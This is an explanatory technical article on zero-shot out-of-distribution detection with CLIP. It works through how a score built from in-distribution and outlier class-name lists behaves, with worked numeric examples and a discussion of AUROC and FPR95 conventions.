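# Zero-shot out-of-distribution detection with CLIP using in-distribution and outlier label sets

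## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what does CLIP bring to it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning system covers. A system that sorts photographs of animals should flag a photograph of a car instead of labelling it as the nearest animal. Most methods for images begin by training a classifier on photographs of the expected classes. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) tested a method that needs only class names. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP is given the names of the expected classes and of classes that might appear as outliers, and the image's score is the share of probability that falls on the expected names.

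### Why a classifier always gives an answer

An image classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns one raw score per class (a logit, $z_k$) into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The $K$ classes are fixed in advance, and the formula has no term for "something else", so the whole probability is divided among the listed classes whatever the image shows. CLIP has the same limitation when it works from a fixed list of names. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a tree that the model labels as a bird.

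Classifiers often give a confident answer for a strange image instead of spreading probability evenly across the classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the top digit received 91% of the probability on average. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

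How much harm this does depends on where the classifier is used. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes an unknown obstacle for an ordinary object when it should alert the driver. Unknown inputs can also be common. Fort and colleagues also worked on identifying bacteria from DNA, where roughly 60–80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from classes that nobody has yet studied, and a classifier of known bacteria would assign all of them to known classes.

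### In-distribution, near-OOD and far-OOD

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the listed classes, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier, if it belongs to none, however odd or ordinary it looks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier with a dog class. A sharp photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals. This is also true for CLIP, even though its training data may well have included thousands of cars, because Ming and colleagues define OOD relative to the task's class names rather than the training data.

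Some outliers are harder to detect than others. Take three standard datasets. CIFAR-100 contains small colour photographs in 100 classes, including fish, flowers, trees and household devices. CIFAR-10 contains photographs in the same format, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street-view pictures. If the ID classes are those of CIFAR-100, SVHN images are far-OOD, because digits look like none of the 100 classes. CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD, because some of the classes are similar even though the two datasets share none. At 32 by 32 pixels, the "pickup truck" and "bus" of CIFAR-100 can be hard to tell from the "truck" and "automobile" of CIFAR-10.

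Fort and colleagues concentrated on near-OOD detection because earlier detectors had reached an AUROC (a ranking score on which guessing gets 50%) close to 99% on the house numbers but only about 85% on CIFAR-10.

Researchers draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD differently, so a claim about "near-OOD performance" means little without the names of the datasets. Zhang and colleagues sort the CIFAR outliers by what the images show. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they sort its outliers by how poorly existing detectors perform on them. On this basis they count iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as far-OOD, while Li and colleagues list it as near-OOD. In the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues also count Places365, a set of scene photographs, as far-OOD, although Fort and colleagues describe it as a harder test than SVHN.

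### Scoring an image and grading the detector

A detector reduces each image to one number and compares it with a threshold. The simplest such number is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$\text{MSP}(x)=\max_{k}\,p(y=k\mid x)$$

Images that score above the threshold count as ID and the rest as outliers. This can work despite the 91% for noise, because a detector only needs a score that tends to be lower for outliers than for ID images, whatever its absolute level. When Hendrycks and Gimpel showed scene photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the top class still got 72% on average, even though the photographs belonged to none of the classes. MSP nevertheless separated them from real CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 95%.

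AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures exactly this kind of ordering. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image gets a higher ID score than a randomly chosen outlier. Take four images:

| Image | True status | ID score |
|---|---|---|
| A | ID | 0.90 |
| B | ID | 0.60 |
| C | outlier | 0.70 |
| D | outlier | 0.20 |

There are four ways to pair an ID image with an outlier. A scores higher than both outliers, C and D, while B scores higher than D but lower than C. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%. (A tie would count as half.) The calculation uses no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all four would leave the AUROC at 75%. It also stays the same if we treat outliers as the class to detect and reverse the order of the scores.

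A deployed system needs a threshold, and the usual measure at a single threshold is FPR95, the false positive rate when the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class. Lower is better. FPR95 depends on whether the in-distribution or out-of-distribution class counts as positive, and researchers disagree about which to use.

If ID is the positive class, the threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID images, and FPR95 is the share of outliers it also accepts. If OOD is positive, the threshold is set to flag 95% of the outliers, and FPR95 is the share of ID images it wrongly flags. The two values can differ widely. Suppose there are 100 ID images and 100 outliers, and 90 of the ID images score above every outlier while the other ten score below every outlier. With OOD as positive, a threshold that flags 95 outliers also flags those ten ID images, so FPR95 is 10%. With ID as positive,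 a threshold that accepts 95 ID images has to fall among those ten, so it accepts every outlier and FPR95 is 100%. The AUROC is 90% in both cases.

Fort and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, following *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018). Ming and colleagues treat ID as positive, as do Li and colleagues and the formulas in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022). *OpenOOD* (2022) also treats ID as positive, but its successor by Zhang and colleagues treats OOD as positive. The medical imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) names OOD as the positive class but sets the FPR95 threshold where 95% of the ID data is classified correctly. These differences don't affect Fort and colleagues' CLIP results, which are reported only as AUROC, but anyone comparing FPR95 figures across later papers has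 to check how each paper defines the metric.

### Outlier exposure with images

MSP uses no information about outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich asked how much a classifier would gain from seeing some, and called the method outlier exposure. They took a trained classifier $f$ and trained it a little further on two kinds of image at once, minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};f(x'))\big]$$

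The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is low when the classifier gives a high probability to the correct class of an ID image. The second term applies to the outlier images, $x'$. $H$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, which is smallest when the output is spread evenly over all the classes. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images. After this training, the classifier's output for an unfamiliar image should be close to uniform, so its MSP should be low.

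For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of images from the web. AUROC, averaged over several sets of test outliers, rose from 89.3% to 97.8% with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and from 73.1% to 87.9% with CIFAR-100. The FPR95 for CIFAR-100 fell from 62.7% to 38.5%, so catching 95% of the outliers still meant falsely flagging more than a third of the ID images.

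The training outliers and the test outliers came from separate sets, and the result depends heavily on this separation. A detector that is trained on trucks as outliers and then flags trucks has only learned one more class. Zhang and colleagues admit that the first version of their benchmark broke this rule, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. With the sets kept apart, the gains still carried over to new kinds of outlier. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers got better at flagging emojis. Variety among the training outliers seems to be what helps. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as the outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and did no better on anything else.

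Fort and colleagues relaxed the condition. Their few-shot version assumes that the team running the system knows which outlier classes to expect and has a few images of each. They added each outlier class to the classifier as a separate class and used the total probability of the ID classes as the score. With a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they reached an AUROC of 98.7% in distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. Their CLIP method uses the same score but doesn't need the outlier images.

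### CLIP as a classifier made of words

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) comes from Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, who described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector $v$, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a string of text into a vector $t$ of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts. In each step the networks process a batch of pairs and compare every image in the batch with every text. Training then raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of all the mismatched ones. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

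$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

To make a classifier, one writes the class names into a template such as "a photo of a dog" and passes each sentence through the text encoder. The template supplies some context, since CLIP learned mostly from captions and a bare word can be ambiguous ("crane" is a bird and a machine). The resulting vectors $t_1,\dots,t_K$ do the work that an ordinary classifier's final layer learns from labelled photographs. For a new image, CLIP computes the cosine with each of them, multiplies by a factor $s$ and applies the softmax:

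$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(v,t_k)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(s\cos(v,t_j)\big)}$$

The factor $s$ is the logit scale, the inverse of what many papers call the temperature. CLIP learns it during training, starting at about 14 with a maximum of 100. In the released model it is 100, according to the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP*.

A factor this large makes the probabilities very sensitive to the cosines. In an example on the same page, CLIP is given a CIFAR-100 image with all 100 class names as candidates, and it assigns 65.31% to "snake" and 12.29% to "turtle". The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so we can calculate that the cosines for the two names differed by about 0.017, even though the probability for "snake" was more than five times as high.

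With the 100 class names of CIFAR-100 as candidates, CLIP will still spread its probability over those names when given a picture of an airplane. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes applying MSP to these probabilities as a standard way of using CLIP for detection. But adding a class to CLIP takes only a line of text, whereas an ordinary classifier needs images and further training. Fort and colleagues had in mind applications where no pictures of the outliers are available but someone can name or describe them. They call the use of such names a very weak form of outlier exposure. It is weak because a name carries less detail than a photograph. However, the names can give more information about the test outliers than the 2018 rule on separate sets would have allowed, since in their main CIFAR tests the outlier names are those of the classes that supply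 the test outliers.

### What "zero-shot" means

Fort and colleagues call their method zero-shot because it involves no training on images of the ID classes or the outliers. The method uses CLIP as OpenAI released it, but it still takes the ID class names as input, along with any outlier names that are available.

Other authors define "zero-shot" differently. For Ming and colleagues, it means that a method is not trained on ID samples, and their own method also uses no outlier names. Wang and colleagues apply the term to a system that trains an additional text encoder on millions of captioned images, because none of this training uses the ID dataset. Li and colleagues object that the term covers only images and so obscures the information a method gets from text. They classify methods by both images and text, and place the method of Fort and colleagues among those for which the OOD images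 are unseen and the OOD texts are known.

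## How is the score computed from two sets of labels?

The method starts with $K$ ID labels, which name the classes the system should recognise, and $O$ outlier labels. For their main test, Fort and colleagues used the 100 class names of CIFAR-100 as ID labels and the ten class names of CIFAR-10 as outlier labels, so $K=100$ and $O=10$. Outlier labels can also be words other than class names. For the house numbers in SVHN, the only outlier label was "number".

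The two lists must not share any labels. If "dog" were in both, CLIP would give both copies the same similarity score for any image, and a photo of a dog would get a p(in) of about 0.5.

### From two lists to one number

The calculation is CLIP's usual classification with a longer list of names. The text encoder has to turn the $K+O$ labels into vectors $t_i$ only once, because they are the same for every image. For a new image $x$ with vector $v$, one softmax covers all the labels together, with $s$ as the logit scale:

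$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(v,t_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+O}\exp\big(s\cos(v,t_j)\big)}$$

With the ID labels numbered first, the probabilities split into two sums:

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i,\qquad p(\text{out}\mid x)=\sum_{i=K+1}^{K+O}p_i=1-p(\text{in}\mid x)$$

The score is p(in), and the detector flags the image as an outlier if p(in) falls below a threshold. In pseudocode:

```
# once, for the whole task
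labels = id_labels + outlier_labels        # K + O names, no overlap
T = [unit_length(text_encoder(template(name))) for name in labels]

# for each image
v = unit_length(image_encoder(image))
p = softmax([s * dot(v, t) for t in T])    # one softmax over all K + O
p_in = sum(p[:K])                          # the ID labels come first
if p_in < threshold: flag the image as an outlier
```

Fort and colleagues used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose image encoder is a vision transformer. They report only AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold, but anyone deploying the method would have to choose one. At a score of 0.5 the two label sets have equal total probability, but this isn't necessarily a good threshold. The usual alternative, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, requires a sample of ID images, which the method otherwise doesn't need.

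### An example with four labels

Suppose the ID labels are "cat" and "dog", the outlier labels are "truck" and "ship", and the logit scale is 100. The cosines below are invented, and the probabilities are rounded.

| Label | List | Truck photo: cosine | Truck photo: probability | Dog photo: cosine | Dog photo: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | ID | 0.19 | 0.0003 | 0.23 | 0.0067 |
| dog | ID | 0.20 | 0.0009 | 0.28 | 0.9929 |
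| truck | outlier | 0.27 | 0.9808 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |
| ship | outlier | 0.23 | 0.0180 | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| **p(in)** | | | **0.0012** | | **0.9995** |

For the truck photo, multiplying by 100 gives logits of 19, 20, 27 and 23. Only the differences between logits matter in a softmax, so we can subtract 27 from each before taking exponentials. This gives $e^{-8}\approx0.0003$ for "cat", $e^{-7}\approx0.0009$ for "dog", 1 for "truck" and $e^{-4}\approx0.0183$ for "ship", which add up to about 1.0196. The ID labels contribute 0.0012 of that total, so p(in) is about 0.001. The same steps give the dog photo a p(in) of about 0.9995, so almost any threshold would separate the two images.

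### What happens without the outlier labels

The truck photo has logits of 19 for "cat" and 20 for "dog". If these are the only labels, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.27 and "dog" 0.73, so CLIP classifies the truck as a dog. The probabilities of the ID labels then sum to 1 for every image, which makes the sum useless as a score.

MSP still ranks the two photos correctly, with 0.73 for the truck photo and 0.993 for the dog photo. But with two ID labels, MSP depends only on the gap between their cosines. Another truck photo might look a little more like a dog, with a cosine of 0.24 for "dog" and the other three cosines unchanged. The gap between "cat" and "dog" is then 0.05, the same as in the dog photo, so both photos get an MSP of 0.993, even though 0.24 is a poor match for "dog" when real dogs score 0.28. When the softmax includes the two outlier labels again, "truck" at 0.27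 outscores "dog" at 0.24, and p(in) drops to about 0.05.

Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023) give a real example of this in *Building One-class Detector for Anything*. Their ID labels were dog breeds, and CLIP could misclassify a butterfly as a Papillon, a small dog with large, fringed ears. They suggest that the shape and colour of the ears caused the error. The breed's name, which is French for "butterfly", may also have contributed. When they added "butterfly" as an outlier label, the probabilities of the dog breeds fell and the detector classified the image as an outlier.

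The outlier labels don't change how the ID labels compare with each other. For any ID label $k$,

$$p_k=p(\text{in}\mid x)\times p(k\mid x,\text{ID labels only})$$

In the first truck photo, the ID labels together now receive only 0.1% of the probability, but "dog" still has 73% of that total. So if a system accepts an image, it can still classify it by picking the ID label with the highest probability.

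### Sum, maximum or difference?

Adding up the ID probabilities has a clear advantage over taking the largest one because the score can stay high when several ID labels match equally well. If a photo matches "cat" and "dog" with cosines of 0.28 for both and low values for "truck" and "ship", each ID label gets about 0.5 and p(in) is above 0.999. That seems right, since the animal belongs to one of the two ID classes. Ge and colleagues nevertheless propose using the largest ID probability from the same softmax, which would give this photo only about 0.5. By the equation above, their score is p(in) multiplied by the MSP over the ID labels, so uncertainty about which ID class is correct lowers it.

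There is also some confusion about which score produced the 2021 results. The paper itself defines the score as the sum. Ge and colleagues, who include Ren and Lakshminarayanan from the 2021 paper, describe it as the softmax probability summed over the outlier labels. This is p(out), so it ranks images in exactly the reverse order of p(in) and gives the same AUROC once the direction is accounted for. But Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, says that he constructs the score as in the 2021 paper and then gives a different formula:

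$$\text{score}(x)=\max_{i\in\text{in}}z_i-\max_{j\in\text{out}}z_j$$

Here $z$ is CLIP's similarity between the image and a label, so the score compares only the best ID label with the best outlier label. In the four-label example, the difference in cosines is −0.07 for the first truck photo and +0.08 for the dog photo, which agrees with p(in). The two scores can disagree when several labels have similar cosines. Suppose an image has cosines of 0.25 for both "cat" and "dog", 0.255 for "truck" and 0.20 for "ship". The difference is slightly negative, which suggests an outlier, but p(in) is about 0.55 because it adds the probabilities of the two ID labels.

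Fort lists an AUROC of 94.68% for CLIP on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the same as the 2021 figure, so we can't tell from the number which formula was used. The sum is better supported, since both the original paper and Ge and colleagues give it.

### Details missing from the 2021 paper

The formula above includes a logit scale, and the pseudocode includes a template such as "a photo of a dog". Fort and colleagues specify neither. They write only $\mathbf{p}=\operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{z})$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of dot products between the image vector and the label vectors. (They call this list an "embedding vector" too, which can confuse a reader who expects the output of one of CLIP's encoders.)

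If we read the formula literally and assume vectors of length 1, the scale is 1. The first truck photo would then get a p(in) of about 0.49 and the dog photo about 0.52, instead of 0.001 and 0.9995. The experiments seem more likely to have used the released model's own scale of 100. Fort's 2022 paper calls the similarity a logit, which would be consistent with this, but it doesn't give a value for the scale either.

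The paper's public code doesn't settle which template and scale to use with CLIP. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the repository collects replications of the paper's key experiments, but the only notebook it describes is for the vision transformer without CLIP. Anyone reproducing the CLIP results therefore has to choose both, and the choice of scale can change the score considerably.

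### The few-shot classifier behind the score

Fort and colleagues took the score from their few-shot method, which learns the outlier classes from a few images of each. In that method, a pretrained network $f$ turns an image into a vector, and a small classifier $h$ turns the vector into $K+O$ probabilities. For the vision transformer, $h$ is a single linear layer.

Training needs a correction because the outlier images are so few. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, while one image from each class of CIFAR-10 makes only ten. The authors therefore oversample the outlier images by a factor of

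$$\Gamma=\frac{|D_{\text{in}}|}{|D_{\text{out}}|}\cdot\frac{O}{K}$$

In this case $\Gamma=5{,}000\times0.1=500$. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so the single image of each outlier class carries the same weight in training as a whole ID class.

In the CLIP version, the image encoder replaces $f$, and the label vectors replace the weights $h$ would have learned. There are no image counts to balance, but the number of labels in each list still affects p(in).

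The few-shot method can also put all the outlier images into one extra class, giving $K+1$ classes in total. The effect on detection depends on the network. For the vision transformer, separate outlier classes mattered more when it had not first been fine-tuned on the ID images. In the bacteria experiments without fine-tuning, 100 examples per outlier class gave an AUROC of 82.17% with separate classes and 80.21% with a single one. With a fine-tuned network and one example per class, the single class did better, at 84.36% against 82.21%. CLIP users can similarly name each outlier class or use one general word, as the paper does with "number" for the ten digits.

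### Why use names, and who would know them?

The few-shot method needs perhaps one to 100 images per outlier class, while the CLIP method needs only a word or a description for each. That makes names the weaker form of outlier exposure. Training on a few CIFAR-10 images can adjust the classifier to how trucks look at 32 by 32 pixels. With only the word "truck", the CLIP method relies on what CLIP has already learned about trucks from captions on the internet. Fort and colleagues attribute the method's success to CLIP's strong pre-training. A name should therefore help little if it was rare in CLIP's training data or mostly had a different meaning there.

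Ge and colleagues give an example of an application where someone knows the outliers' names but has no images of them. The developers of a system that detects people could easily list other things that often appear in photos, such as animals, buildings, cars and food, but collecting images of them all would take much more work. The labels can be as specific as the developers' knowledge allows. For a butterfly, Ge and colleagues suggest "butterfly", "red admiral butterfly" or "a photograph of red admiral butterfly".

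Developers could also add names to the outlier list while a system is in use. Fort and colleagues propose their few-shot method partly because developers who regularly retrain a model can add each newly discovered outlier to the training data. With CLIP, they could instead add the outlier's name to the list, without retraining.

*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* also finds that CLIP detects outliers better when it has their actual class names, but points out that nobody has access to those names in a practical open-world setting. Ge and colleagues accept that a list of outlier labels will be incomplete. They give the example of a dog detector with the ID labels "Husky", "Papillon" and "Dobermann" and the outlier labels "Cat", "Bird" and "Person", which will also encounter wolves, bunnies and violins. The wolf is likely to be the hardest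 of these to reject. If CLIP scores it as much more similar to "Husky" than to any of the outlier labels, p(in) will be close to 1 and the detector will accept the wolf as a dog.

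## What does p(in) measure, and what shifts it?

p(in) measures how well the ID labels as a group match an image compared with the outlier labels as a group. Changing either list or the logit scale can therefore give the same image a very different score. Although p(in) lies between 0 and 1, it isn't the probability that the image is in-distribution.

### The score as a difference between two lists

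We can summarise each list by its log-sum-exp (LSE), the logarithm of its total in the softmax:

$$\text{LSE}_{\text{in}}=\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s\cos(v,t_i)},\qquad \text{LSE}_{\text{out}}=\log\sum_{j=K+1}^{K+O}e^{s\cos(v,t_j)}$$

The ID labels' share of the softmax is then

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{e^{\text{LSE}_{\text{in}}}}{e^{\text{LSE}_{\text{in}}}+e^{\text{LSE}_{\text{out}}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{LSE}_{\text{in}}-\text{LSE}_{\text{out}})}}=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\text{LSE}_{\text{in}}-\text{LSE}_{\text{out}}$$

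where the middle step divides the top and bottom by $e^{\text{LSE}_{\text{in}}}$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. For the first truck photo in the four-label example, $\Delta=20.31-27.02=-6.7$, and for the dog photo $\Delta=28.01-20.31=7.7$. Since the sigmoid always increases, ranking images by $\Delta$ gives the same order as ranking them by p(in).

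In practice it is safer to store $\Delta$ than p(in), because in single-precision arithmetic p(in) rounds to exactly 1 once $\Delta$ passes about 17. An outlier at 18 would then tie with an ID image at 25. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same score at a logit scale of 100 and gives CLIP's typical cosines as around 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatched pair. At that scale, a lead of 0.2 gives a $\Delta$ of about 20 when the lists are short.

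p(in) depends only on the difference between the two lists' LSE values, so adding the same amount to every cosine leaves it unchanged. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the image matches any label. Suppose we show the four-label detector a violin, and the cosines are 0.15 for "cat", 0.16 for "dog", 0.12 for "truck" and 0.13 for "ship". All four are poor matches, but $\Delta$ is 3 and p(in) is 0.95.

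p(in) would be a real probability under some strong assumptions. Suppose that $e^{s\cos(v,t)}$ were proportional to $p(x\mid t)$, the probability of this image given the label $t$. Averaging over the labels in each list would give $p(x\mid\text{in})$ and $p(x\mid\text{out})$, and the score would become

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{K\,p(x\mid\text{in})}{K\,p(x\mid\text{in})+O\,p(x\mid\text{out})}$$

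This is Bayes' rule with $K/(K+O)$ as the prior probability of an ID image. It assumes every image belongs to one of the listed labels and all the labels are equally common. The violin violates the first assumption. The second is arbitrary, because the prior depends on the lengths of the label lists, not on how often outliers occur. With 100 ID labels and 10 outlier labels, the implied prior is 91%, whether one image in ten or one in a thousand is an outlier.

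### What the logit scale changes

The logit scale determines whether the score compares the best labels in the two lists or their averages. The LSE of $n$ labels is never less than the largest logit and never exceeds it by more than $\log n$. If $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ are the highest cosines in the two lists, then

$$m_{\text{in}}-m_{\text{out}}-\frac{\log O}{s}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta}{s}\;\le\;m_{\text{in}}-m_{\text{out}}+\frac{\log K}{s}$$

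As $s$ grows, both correction terms shrink to zero, and $\Delta/s$ approaches the best ID cosine minus the best outlier cosine. This is the difference formula Fort gave in 2022, so the two descriptions of the CLIP score agree in the limit.

At a scale of 100, p(in) can favor one label set even when the best single match is in the other. With the CIFAR-100 names as ID labels and the CIFAR-10 names as outlier labels, the corrections can lower the difference by up to 0.023 or raise it by up to 0.046. These are large changes, since a gap of 0.017 already makes one label five times as probable as another. The earlier image that matched "cat" and "dog" equally well and "truck" slightly better had a p(in) of about 0.55. Its p(in) falls below 0.5 at a scale of about 139 and is only 0.01 at 1,000, because the small lead of "truck" then outweighs the advantage of two good ID matches.

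At a low scale the exponentials are nearly straight lines, and the score depends on averages:

$$\Delta\approx\log\frac{K}{O}+s\,\big(\overline{\cos}_{\text{in}}-\overline{\cos}_{\text{out}}\big)$$

The bars denote the average cosine over each list. The truck photo averages 0.195 for the ID labels and 0.25 for the outlier labels, and the dog photo averages 0.255 and 0.195. At a scale of 1, these differences are so small that the second term hardly matters, so the two photos score almost the same (0.486 and 0.515). Both scores are close to $K/(K+O)$, which is 0.5 for two labels in each list. With 100 ID labels and ten outlier labels, the same differences in averages would give scores of about 0.904 and 0.914.

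With only one label in each list, a low scale would compress the scores without changing their order. With longer lists it can also change the order, because the score then depends more on the average cosine in each list, which dilutes a single strong match. For example, if 100 ID labels all have a cosine of 0.20, raising "dog" to 0.28 raises the highest cosine by 0.08 but the average by only 0.0008.

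Jiang and colleagues report a test that shows how much averaging worsens detection, although they present it as a comparison of formulas rather than of scales. Their ID labels are the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and they normally use 10,000 outlier labels. One of their alternative scores is the sum of the ID cosines minus 0.1 times the sum of the outlier cosines. With these list lengths, that score equals 1,000 times the difference between the average ID cosine and the average outlier cosine, and p(in) ranks images by the same difference as the scale approaches zero. The alternative score's AUROC, averaged over four sets of outliers, was 81.27%, compared with 93.76% for the softmax sum at a scale of 100.

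Raising the scale above 100 hurt performance much less. In a separate test that averaged the score over groups of outlier labels, AUROC was 94.21% at a scale of 100 and 93.10% at 1,000. They also tried much lower scales, but many of those results are nearly the same as the ones for higher scales, which suggests that the temperatures were mislabelled. The comparison with plain averages is better evidence of the effect of low scales.

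### What the number of labels changes

If an image matches every label equally well, each label gets the same probability and

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{K}{K+O}$$

at any scale. An image that tells CLIP nothing therefore scores 0.91 with 100 ID labels and ten outlier labels, and 0.09 with the lists reversed. With 100 ID labels and the single outlier label "number", it scores 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the image in the first and third cases and reject it in the second.

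The list length can matter even when CLIP recognises the image. Suppose that one ID label matches, that its cosine is 0.08 above that of every outlier label, and that the other ID labels are too far below to count. At a scale of 100, the lead of 0.08 makes the matching label $e^8\approx2{,}981$ times as probable as any single outlier label, so

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{2981}{2981+O}$$

The table gives the result for lists of different lengths and for an outlier image on which the best ID label leads by only 0.02.

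| Outlier labels | ID image, lead of 0.08 | Outlier image, lead of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.0007 |

The ID image has the higher score in every row, so the AUROC for these two images is always 100%. But a threshold of 0.5 separates them only in the first three rows and rejects both in the last. Multiplying the number of equally similar outlier labels by ten lowers $\Delta$ by $\log 10\approx2.3$ for both images, which changes their scores but not their order.

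FPR95 doesn't show the shift either, because it uses a new threshold for each list. A deployed system gets no such adjustment if its developers extend the list but keep the old threshold.

Jiang and colleagues provide a fairly clean test of this, since they also tried outlier labels drawn at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. Going from 1,000 random words to 50,000 changed AUROC from 91.67% to 92.16% and FPR95 from 35.69% to 34.03%. They averaged p(in) over 100 groups, so each group grew from 10 words to 500. If the extra words matched the images about as well as the first ones did, $\Delta$ would have fallen by about 3.9 in every group, which is enough to lower a p(in) of 0.90 to 0.15 without either metric revealing it.

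p(in) depends on how close the outlier labels are as well as how many there are. The table assumes that every outlier label is exactly 0.08 below the matching ID label, but in a real list most would be much further below. If 100 of the 10,000 labels were 0.08 below and the other 9,900 were 0.15 below, p(in) would still be about 0.97. One very close label can lower p(in) more than thousands of distant ones. An outlier label that ties with the matching ID label limits p(in) to 0.5, however short the list is.

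Synonyms also count as separate labels. If each outlier label had an exact synonym with the same cosine, the outlier total would double, even though the list would contain no new information. The p(in) of a clear dog photo would barely change, from 0.9995 to 0.9991. The borderline image's p(in) would drop from 0.55 to 0.38, so a threshold of 0.5 would now classify it as an outlier.

One possible correction is to replace each list's total with its average, which subtracts $\log(K/O)$ from $\Delta$. This exactly cancels the shift when the added labels match as well as the old ones. But irrelevant labels cause almost no shift, so the correction would raise the score needlessly. Resetting the threshold on a sample of ID images after each change to the lists works in both cases.

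AUROC changes when new labels affect some images more than others. Adding "wolf" to the outlier labels of a dog detector should lower p(in) sharply for wolves and only slightly for most dogs, which improves the ranking of dogs above wolves. It may also lower p(in) for huskies, which makes the ranking worse. Because AUROC depends only on this ranking, p(in) can shift a lot while AUROC stays the same or improves.

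### Swapping the two datasets

Researchers often test a pair of datasets twice, with each serving once as the ID set. When p(in) is computed with both label lists, the second test gives no new information about AUROC.

Let $A$ and $B$ be the two datasets, and let $S(x)$ be the share of probability on the labels of $A$. When $A$ is the ID set, p(in) is $S(x)$. For randomly chosen images $a$ from $A$ and $b$ from $B$,

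$$\text{AUROC}_A=P\big(S(a)>S(b)\big)+\tfrac12P\big(S(a)=S(b)\big)$$

When $B$ is the ID set, the same softmax gives p(in) $=1-S(x)$, so

$$\text{AUROC}_B=P\big(1-S(b)>1-S(a)\big)+\tfrac12P\big(1-S(b)=1-S(a)\big)$$

The condition $1-S(b)>1-S(a)$ is equivalent to $S(a)>S(b)$, and ties are unchanged, so the two AUROCs are equal. The proof holds for any model, number of labels and logit scale, as long as these and the test images are the same in both directions. This is why Fort and colleagues list 94.68% for both directions of their CIFAR test, and the two entries should count as one result.

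The symmetry requires both label lists. With only the ID labels, MSP uses the 100 names of CIFAR-100 in one direction and the ten names of CIFAR-10 in the other, so the two AUROCs can differ. The largest ID probability from the combined softmax, which Ge and colleagues prefer, isn't symmetric either, because the largest probabilities in the two lists don't add up to 1. Fort's score, the difference between the scores of the best label in each list, only changes sign when the lists swap, so it has the same symmetry as the sum of the ID probabilities.

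FPR95, however, can change when the datasets are swapped. With ID as the positive class, the threshold must accept 95% of ID samples, and the swap changes which dataset those samples come from. The swapped value equals the FPR95 that the original direction would give with OOD as the positive class. The two values can be as far apart as the 10% and 100% in the earlier example, so the two directions are separate results for a paper that reports FPR95.

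### Is this the wrong question?

A broader criticism of the field seems to apply to a score that compares two lists. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on a classifier of the ID classes have a flaw that better scoring formulas can't fix. These detectors measure either how uncertain the classifier is about which ID class to choose or how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. Neither measurement establishes whether the image comes from a different distribution.

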